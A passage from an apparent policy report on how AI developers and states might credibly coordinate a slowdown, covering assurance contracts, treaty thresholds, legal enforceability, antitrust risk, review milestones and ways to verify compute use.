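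The pledges also need enforcement. Once all three have signed, C would still get 12 by racing secretly but only 10 by keeping its word. To deter C, the penalty has to be above 2, or above 4 if the others have only an even chance of catching it. A's pledge should also have an expiry date, so that B can't activate it a year later when it suits B. If an outside lawyer holds the signatures until all have arrived, B can't take advantage of A's willingness to sign by demanding better terms.

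The pledges must also define what each developer has promised. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. He contrasts this with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would.

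### Paying people to sign

An assurance contract can still fail among people who would all benefit from it. If A expects B to refuse, signing gains A nothing, and B may think the same about A. To solve this problem, Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, had the organiser promise signers a refund plus a bonus if too few people sign.

Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes Tabarrok's simplest example. Ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800, so each has to give $80. Suppose the bonus is $5. If the other nine agree to give, the tenth gains $20 by giving too, because the project then goes ahead. If someone else refuses, anyone who agreed to give gets the $5 bonus. Giving is better in either case, so economists call it a dominant strategy. If everyone understands this, all ten give and the organiser never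 pays a bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

A foundation could offer each of the three developers $50 million if it signs and another refuses. This might persuade a developer that expects to gain from a joint delay but doubts the others will sign. It would do little to persuade one that expects to lose billions from a joint delay, since that developer could be bound if the others signed too. Tabarrok's example also assumes that everyone values the good at more than they pay for it, but developers disagree about whether a joint delay is worth more than they would give up.

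### What thresholds have done to treaties

Governments have had mixed results with these rules. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to join in 2001, the protocol could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold made this form of hold-up possible.

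The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter rule, under which the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Similarly, Britain's 1919 guarantee to France depended on an American guarantee that never took effect.

A treaty on AI could require only the states able to train the most capable models to join before it takes effect. With the United States and China among them, neither would have to hold back before the other was bound. Requiring ten more countries to join would make the treaty look more impressive but give each of their governments a veto.

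### Experiments with conditional promises

People can also make offers with different conditions. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied a mechanism in which each person chooses a number *k* and offers to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total. The mechanism then finds the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose five developers are asked to delay, and three choose 3, one chooses 5 and one refuses. The first three delay and the other two carry on, so a single refusal does not stop the three from cooperating. In the paper's laboratory experiments, groups using conditional offers contributed more than groups whose members just decided how much to give.

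In *Price Carbon — I Will If You Will* (2015), the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft criticised climate talks in which each country names its own target. They proposed that countries agree on one carbon price, which each would adopt if the others did. Suppose ten players have $10 each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put in a pot and divides it equally. Each dollar returns only 20 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if everyone must give the amount of the lowest pledge, each player does best by pledging all $10, and everyone ends up with $20. A player who pledges only $3 lowers everyone's contribution to $3 and finishes with $13.

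Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the idea in 2021 by having people negotiate contributions to a public good. The players had different costs and benefits, and nobody had to take part. Negotiating one uniform commitment produced more cooperation than negotiating separate promises or a package tailored to each player, whether or not the experimenters enforced the result.

Under this rule, if A offered to delay for six weeks, B for four and C for eight, all three would delay for four. B could not gain by offering less in the hope that the others would do more. But a four-week delay may matter little to a developer with a six-month lead and ruin one that is about to run out of money, so the developer with the most to lose will set a low limit for all of them.

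### A pledge for researchers

A 2026 proposal would let AI researchers pledge, without waiting for their employers, to stop working on more capable models for a set number of months if enough colleagues across the frontier companies pledged the same. They might take leave, refuse to work on anything but safety, or walk out. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company, without naming the companies, so that people could see support growing before anyone took a risk. The proposal was modelled on a moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists agreed to stop working towards organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

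The practical obstacles are serious. The website has to check that each signer works at a frontier company, and verifying a work email address may always carry some risk of exposing its owner. People who leave a company would need to withdraw their pledges. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and foreigners on American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, although some now have citizenship or permanent residence. Researchers in China could face worse consequences than losing their jobs.

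Excluding Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to organise, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign. One estimate put the slower companies two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless their researchers joined too. A walkout will achieve less as AI systems take over more of the research.

The number of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is a poor guide to how many would promise to stop work, because signing a statement addressed to the government is much easier. Even if many people pledged, A would not know how many would keep their pledges once the threshold was reached.

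### Starting small

If A and B cannot agree on a pledge, they can start with small steps and increase the stakes. As explained in the previous chapter, this can fail because an exploiter will match a small concession if a much larger prize comes next. A and B can avoid this by raising the stakes slowly, so that the next prize is never much larger than the present one.

In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), Joel Watson models two partners who choose how much is at stake over time. Each may be a cooperative type or a type that wants to betray the other. If they start small enough, two cooperative partners can build up to full cooperation, however little they trust each other at first. The low early stakes limit the damage from a betrayal. If neither partner betrays the other when an uncooperative one would have had reason to, each becomes more confident that the other is cooperative.

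To see how fast the stakes can grow, suppose A and B review each other's conduct at regular intervals, and each review has a 20 percent chance of exposing an exploiter. An exploiter that waits until after the next review has an 80 percent chance of still being trusted. It gains by waiting only if the stakes grow by more than 25 percent in the meantime, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If they double, it will behave well and wait, but if they grow by only 20 percent, it does better to cheat at once, while little is at stake.

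*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models players who can increase their cooperation but never take it back, so the only way to punish a cheat is to refuse to go further. Suppose A and B each have 90 sites to open to the other's inspectors. Each time a site is opened, its owner loses 1 in secrets and the other side gains 1.5. If they plan to open 30 each at first, A could avoid a loss of 30 by keeping its own closed, but it would miss a net gain of 0.5 on each of the 60 pairs of sites left, which is also 30. The first step can therefore be no larger than 30. By the same reasoning, the second can be no larger than 20 and the third about 13.

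The steps shrink because the size of each depends on the value of the cooperation still to come. A planned last step always fails, since neither side has any further cooperation to withhold. When the benefits of cooperation taper off smoothly, as in most of the cases Lockwood and Thomas consider, the two sides stop short of the level that would be best for both, even if they are very patient.

### Why a late jump in capability undermines small steps

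These methods work badly if the largest prize arrives suddenly. The exploiter described earlier faces a 20 percent chance of exposure at each review. If the stakes start at 1 and grow by 20 percent a round, they will be about 6.2 after ten reviews, but the exploiter will have only an 11 percent chance of still being trusted. It can therefore expect about 0.7 by waiting, which is less than 1, so it should cheat at the start. But if AI capability jumps and the stakes after the tenth review are 100, the exploiter can expect nearly 11 by waiting. It will cooperate for ten rounds, and A will learn almost nothing from its good behaviour.

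A has the same problem if either A or B doubts that A will show restraint in the future. A company may keep every agreement about testing and incident reports for two years, then face a choice about a system that could win it the whole market. Its record would mostly cover decisions where it had little to gain by cheating.

More frequent reviews can help if progress is fast but steady. According to Felstead, METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the stakes grew at that rate, they would rise by 19 percent between monthly reviews and 68 percent between quarterly ones. With a 20 percent chance of exposure at each review, A and B would need monthly reviews to stay below the 25 percent limit.

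More frequent reviews cannot divide a single decisive breakthrough into small steps. A and B could instead agree to stop before each large increase in capability and check each other's compliance, similar to the thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed in November. A and B would have to know roughly where the breakthrough will come, and agree on the stopping points before either is close enough to try for it.

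### When a statement binds a state

A government can bind itself in international law without signing anything, by making a public statement with the intention of being bound. Nobody has to offer anything in return or formally accept the statement. Other states may then rely on it and insist that the government honour it. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 to stop its nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would finish that year's tests and then move underground. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgment of December 1974, the Court held that these announcements bound France, so it had nothing further to decide.

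Courts interpret such statements narrowly. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because its judgment had covered only tests in the atmosphere. In a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali in 1986, the judges found that Mali's president had not bound his country by telling a news agency that Mali would accept a commission's findings. They reasoned that the two countries could have made an agreement if they had wanted to be bound. A and B are often in this position, since they could sign an agreement but have not.

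In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out ten guiding principles for unilateral declarations. The most relevant for AI are these:

| Guiding principle | How it would apply to a promise about AI |
|---|---|
| The speaker must have the authority to bind the state | Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do. A treasury secretary might, but only within his own field |
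| The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt favours the narrower reading | "We will train no model above this limit before 2028" might bind a state, but "minimum guardrails" would not |
| A state cannot impose obligations on another without its consent | Bessent's account of what China accepted in Shenzhen could not bind China |
| A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily | A court would consider how far others had relied on it and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed |

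The last principle gives state A some protection after it has acted. If state B had clearly promised to delay, and A had opened its data centres because of that promise, B would find it harder to justify withdrawing. But the two states would need a court with jurisdiction over both, and B could argue that a leap in AI capability was a fundamental change of circumstances. A would mostly be relying on B being embarrassed to break a legal duty.

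Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) restricts what states may do after signing a treaty but before it enters into force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, unless the wait becomes unduly long.

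The duty is narrow. A state that had signed a treaty limiting training runs could probably keep training ordinary models, since it could still comply once the treaty took effect. Training a system the treaty was meant to prevent would be much harder to defend. A state can also escape the duty by announcing that it won't join the treaty. In 2002 the United States told the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party to the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, which it had signed 16 months earlier. Article 18 is therefore most useful to A against a partner that wants to keep the credit for signing while it prepares to race.

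### When a promise binds a company

Companies usually bind themselves by contract, which in American law requires each side to give something in exchange. Under an exception called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without an exchange if whoever made it should have expected someone to act on it, that person did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

The best-known American case resembles A's situation. Joseph Hoffman, a baker in Wisconsin, wanted to open a Red Owl grocery shop, and the company assured him that $18,000 would be enough. On its advice he bought a small grocery to gain experience, sold it, and then sold his bakery. Red Owl kept raising the amount, and the negotiations collapsed. In 1965 Wisconsin's highest court held that Hoffman could recover his losses even though the two sides had never agreed on a complete contract.

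Silence can have the same effect in Australia. In *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), a property owner demolished a building and started on a new one because he believed a retailer was about to sign a lease. The retailer knew about the work but had told its lawyers to go slow, and it withdrew when the new building was about 40 percent complete. The High Court held the retailer liable. English courts, by contrast, generally let people use promissory estoppel only as a defence.

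Most of what AI companies have said would not meet these tests. In June, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A court would probably read this as a forecast, and the statement does not specify how long Anthropic would pause or which developers would have to join. A would have a stronger basis for a claim if B had said, "We will delay our next run by six weeks if you do so first."

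Even then, A would win money years later, often no more than it had spent relying on the promise, and no court could restore its lead. Voluntary pledges can also gain legal weight indirectly. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department cited the White House accord in guidance it issued on 3 December. A signer under investigation might therefore have to explain why it lacked the controls it had promised.

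If A competes with B, a more basic problem is that B's promise to hold back a product may be illegal, and courts do not enforce illegal agreements. The more clearly B promises to delay, the more its promise looks like an antitrust violation.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

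A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association that barred its members from bidding against one another on price argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

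He applies this to a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger is dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a pausing agreement, the risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

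The assurance contract between A, B and C has the same problem. The conditions, monitoring and penalties that would make it reliable would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

### The suit over the September statements

Companies can be sued without signing anything. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

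The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. In their complaint, quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. They treat Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

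Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need for slower development but call Amodei's approach a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

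An obvious weakness of the suit is that none of the endorsements set a speed or a date, so it would be hard to say what each company had agreed to do. Companies can also respond to the same danger in the same way without any agreement. But the case was still going in November, when the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

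A company can get into legal trouble even if nobody accepts its offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only large rival. A public statement that A will delay if B does has a similar form, although its purpose is very different. A takes less legal risk if it announces its own delay and gives its own reasons, as Anthropic did in November, but B then has less of a promise to rely on.

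### What US enforcers have said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to Amodei's request for a waiver within days. Giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the companies wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors.

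Stanley Woodward, who runs antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports him saying that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. His department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

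Former enforcers also oppose an exemption, largely because they think safety work is already legal. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case.

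These positions are less reassuring to A than they sound, because Kanter and Woodward were talking mainly about sharing information and solving safety problems, whereas A wants B to slow down.

### What companies can do now

The table ranks forms of cooperation from least to most legally risky for American companies. The details of each arrangement could change where it ranks.

| Form of cooperation | Probable position under US antitrust law |
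|---|---|
| Each company delays a run for its own reasons | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a law | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| They share warnings about attacks, faults and incidents | Probably lawful if they leave out business plans |
| They test models together | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| They write common safety standards | Depends on whether the standards exclude rivals or limit output |
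| A shared auditor can pause each company's work | Uncertain |
| They agree to delay their runs or releases | High risk, possibly illegal *per se* |

The best precedent for sharing warnings is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC. They said that companies exchanging technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, as long as they did not exchange information on matters such as prices, output or strategy. Mondaq thinks this approach could extend to model vulnerabilities, misuse and defences, but sees more risk in discussions of training investment, release dates and the pace of development. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers joint tests and threat sharing lawful, but thinks an agreement to slow innovation would be hard to defend.

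The Hindustan Times notes that the signers of the White House accord also promised to meet regularly to develop industry standards. Legal 500 points out that the accord gives them no immunity, so a president's signature on it would not protect them if they used those meetings to compare training schedules.

Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs or state governments, though a court may find the reasoning persuasive. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and wants the agencies to say when they would apply the rule of reason.

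A can include the legal risk in its break-even calculation. With the original payoffs, A had to be 67 percent sure that B would cooperate. If a joint delay also carried a 30 percent chance of legal costs worth 3, the value of cooperation would fall from 10 to 9.1, and A would need to be 72 percent sure. The change is modest, but a company that thought a court might also stop the joint delay after two weeks would have to lower its estimate of the value of cooperation further.

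Legislation would deal with both the legal risk and the doubts about B. If Congress required every developer to stop at a capability threshold, the companies would be obeying the law and would have little need for an agreement. A, B and C could lawfully campaign together for such a law, and none would have to slow down until it bound all three. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, unless it took effect only once China had adopted a similar one.

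## Planning for the partner not to join

A's lawyers may rule out an agreement with B, or B may not want one. A then needs a plan that lets it benefit if B cooperates anyway and carry on if B doesn't. A has to decide which steps to take before it knows whether B will cooperate, when to check on B, and what to do if B isn't cooperating by then.

### Which steps to take now

A can sort its steps by asking what each would be worth if B never cooperated. Some are worth taking even then. Others would leave A worse off, but A could set a date after which the loss would stop growing. If a step would leave A worse off without B's cooperation and can't be undone, A should wait until B commits before taking it.

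| When to act | If A is a company | If A is a state |
|---|---|---|
| Now, whatever B does | Fix security faults, move staff to safety work | Fund verification research, train inspectors |
| Now, if A can stop on a set date | Delay a run two weeks at a time, hold back a release | Postpone a government training run |
| Only after B commits | Dismantle a computing cluster, pause for longer than its lead | Admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites, sell more chips to a rival |

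Anthropic's six-week delay covers the top two rows. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. These changes are useful even if no rival follows. The delay is only partly reversible. Anthropic can end it after its January review but can't get the lost weeks back, although smaller research projects have continued and will make up part of them.

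The three steps of Amodei's September plan sort measures by who has to take part, not by whether they can be undone. For example, a company can admit outside evaluators without a partner, but it cannot undo what they have learned. Limits agreed between companies have to wait for legal protection as well as for B to join. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing American protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

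Even people who doubt that a slowdown is wise can find steps for the top row. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They look for measures that have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. Their list includes better verification technology and groundwork for diplomacy. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, which might make China less willing to cooperate. So A should also consider how B will react to steps that look safe for A.

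### A review date with numbers

Suppose A is considering a six-week delay starting on 1 March and thinks B is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A asks B to let an outside auditor read the usage records of B's largest data centre by 31 January. A sincere partner would have a 0.8 chance of meeting this milestone, since lawyers or security worries might hold it up. An insincere partner would have a 0.3 chance.

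Out of 100 such partners, 50 would be sincere and 50 insincere. Of these, 40 sincere partners and 15 insincere ones would meet the milestone. A's estimate of the probability that B is sincere therefore rises to 40/55, or 0.73, if B meets the milestone, and falls to 10/45, or 0.22, if B misses it. The table compares these estimates with the break-even threshold of 0.67, assuming that sincere partners always cooperate and insincere ones never do.

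| Situation | A's estimate | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 0.5, below the threshold | Does safety work it wants anyway and prepares for a delay |
| B meets the milestone | 0.73, above the threshold | Starts the delay and checks on B again after two weeks |
| B misses the milestone | 0.22, below the threshold | Starts its training run on time and keeps the safety work |

Under the payoffs used to calculate that threshold, A can expect 4 if it decides today, because at 0.5 it does better to carry on as before. If A waits for the review, it can expect 5.6 if B meets the milestone and 2.9 if B misses it. B has a 55 percent chance of meeting it, so A's expected payoff from waiting is 4.4. This is 0.4 more than A can expect from deciding today, so A should wait unless the delay would lower its payoff by more than that.

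The estimate of 0.73 leaves little room for error. If one sincere partner in ten were unable to delay, the chance that B cooperates would be only 0.65, and A should not start the delay. A could instead ask for proof that B's board has approved a delay, or shorten its own delay so that it has less to lose. A missed deadline doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation. If B then met two more milestones of the same kind, A's estimate would rise back to just above 0.67, provided each was independent evidence.

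A milestone helps only if B's meeting or missing it could change what A does. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that signers of the White House accord agreed to on 3 December. These are easy to check, but A would learn little from them. Most insincere signers will probably also hire an auditor by 31 December, so A would learn no more from B hiring one than from B signing the accord. If B missed the date, A would think B less likely to cooperate, but A was already planning to carry on as before. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the commitments hardly go beyond what leading developers had already promised.

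Anthropic has also set itself a target of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A rival could learn more from whether the framework contains a number than from whether it appears on time.

A milestone should be worded so that B can clearly fail to meet it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government objects that the accord's signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls. Nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way, so A should ask B for a milestone that states what B "will" do and by what date.

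### What A can observe

A's review is only as good as its information about B. The table lists the main sources as they stood in early December 2026.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and company filings | What B sells, and delays it has to disclose to investors | Private training | In use |
| Satellites and electricity use | Large data centres | What the chips are doing | In use |
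| Inspections | Which chips are on a site | Chips kept elsewhere | In use for export controls |
| Location checks by signal delay | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Chips in storage or transit | Possible within about a year |
| Evaluators inside the company | Training plans and safety practices | Whatever the company withholds | Begun at Anthropic |
| Audited records of computing use | How much computing goes to research | Computing outside the records | Proposed |
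| Cryptographic proofs | Which model wrote a reply | Other work on other chips | Prototype |
| Guarantee processors on chips | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Chips without them | Proposed |

Public information can confirm a delay only roughly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the day the run starts. But Anthropic told investors in a 26 October filing that it had chosen to delay a run "for more than a month". A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company moved something. If B is a listed company, A should therefore check its filings before its blog.

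Satellite images are good for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that one detection program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. Outsiders cannot rule out that a state is hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a cluster of 100,000 would be hard to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million would still be unaccounted for after a fuller search.

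A determined cheat can fool inspectors who count chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers, with serial-number stickers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run. They also rate highly a cheaper method that times how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers nearby. A chip that has moved to another country will take too long. Both methods show where chips are, which is most of what enforcing export controls requires, but A also wants to know whether B is training a new model on them.

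A would need B's own records for that. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into research on new capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals about every two weeks. Auditors would check the logs and a random sample of projects. They argue a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent.

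*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives a reason to watch research as well as training runs. If B delays a run but keeps improving its methods, it builds a "software overhang" of unused progress and can leap forward when the run starts. A would then lose ground even though B kept its promise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check limits on research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors can look for signs of its use.

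Evaluators inside a rival company could check both its records and its plans. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Developers have not yet given evaluators full access, but if a rival agrees to admit them, they are the best source of information about it available today.

Technical proofs could reduce the need to reveal secrets, but they still require too much computing or are incomplete. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. It needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as producing the reply normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes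 a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust, but finding undeclared clusters is outside its scope.

The most ambitious proposal would build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm how the chip had been used, or block uses that the parties had agreed to ban. Two states that distrusted each other could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

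Before such chips could reassure anyone, the states would need a design that neither suspects of containing a back door, inspectors in the factories, and a register of all the powerful chips made without the processor. Testers would also take apart a sample of the finished chips. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but A cannot use it for a delay that starts in March.

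David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. State A should assume that it can verify a complete shutdown of known sites much better than a partial slowdown.

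Some things may remain impossible to verify. Inspectors could once measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that a model's weights and code give no such outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that closer inspection also reveals more secrets. It considers a more modest agreement in which each state declares its largest training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them, but may still carry them out. State A could ask for this as a milestone before asking for restraint.

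### How long a breach could stay hidden

A must also judge whether it would discover cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that both stop improving their AI, after which one secretly starts again. The follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which shortens the time it needs.

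The table's right-hand column applies Gan's formula to a leader that wants at most a 10 percent chance of the follower catching up undetected.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which the leader must detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.5 months |

In Gan's example, neither country would pay for monitoring that good, because each gains too little from cooperation to fund a system that detects cheating in less than 18 months on average. With an 18-month average, a breach that began on the first day would have about an even chance of succeeding. Much weaker monitoring can still deter cheating, because a country that cheats risks losing the benefits of the pause. At the start, a system that takes 31 months on average is enough to deter the follower, although 68 percent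 of breaches would succeed if the follower tried them anyway.

Voluntary cooperation in this example can last about 19 months before adequate monitoring becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative and describe countries. Companies have less time, since a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If B is only six weeks behind, quarterly reviews would be far too infrequent. A should schedule its reviews according to how fast B could catch up, and hold them more often as a pause goes on.

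### What hedging costs

A fallback protects A if B does not join, but it can also make B less likely to join. If A keeps a training run ready to start, B may suspect that A never meant to hold back. Some observers have been similarly suspicious of OpenAI's rule that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the rule as permission to cut corners if someone else does. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others did "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

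One reply is to keep the fallback private. This avoids provoking B but gives up a deterrent. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that expects no response will cheat. But if it sees a 32 percent chance that the other will find out in time and start racing again, it gains nothing by cheating. The threat to resume racing is believable because the victim would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait, compared with 1.0 by racing. A secret fallback would not deter B, because B would not know about it, and if it leaked, it would look worse than one that A had announced.

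Publishing the trigger usually works better than keeping it secret. A could announce that it will resume the delayed run if B starts a run above a stated size before 1 June. B would then know how to avoid the trigger, and an honest B would lose little by agreeing. The fallback should restore A's speed but leave A's safeguards in place, because a plan to drop them would give B reason to doubt that A cared about safety. A should keep some details private, such as where it stores its model weights. A's lawyers may object to naming B, since a public condition on a rival's output could resemble the offer that got Valassis into trouble. A could refer instead to any developer above a certain size, though this might not remove the risk.

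The opposite problem arises when B feels too sure of A. Suppose B values the freedom it would lose by committing at 1, and A's delay at 4. If B expects A to delay anyway, it does better to stay vague and keep its freedom, much as states do when they fear entrapment by an ally. If A says it will cancel the delay unless B commits, B should commit if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that A means it.

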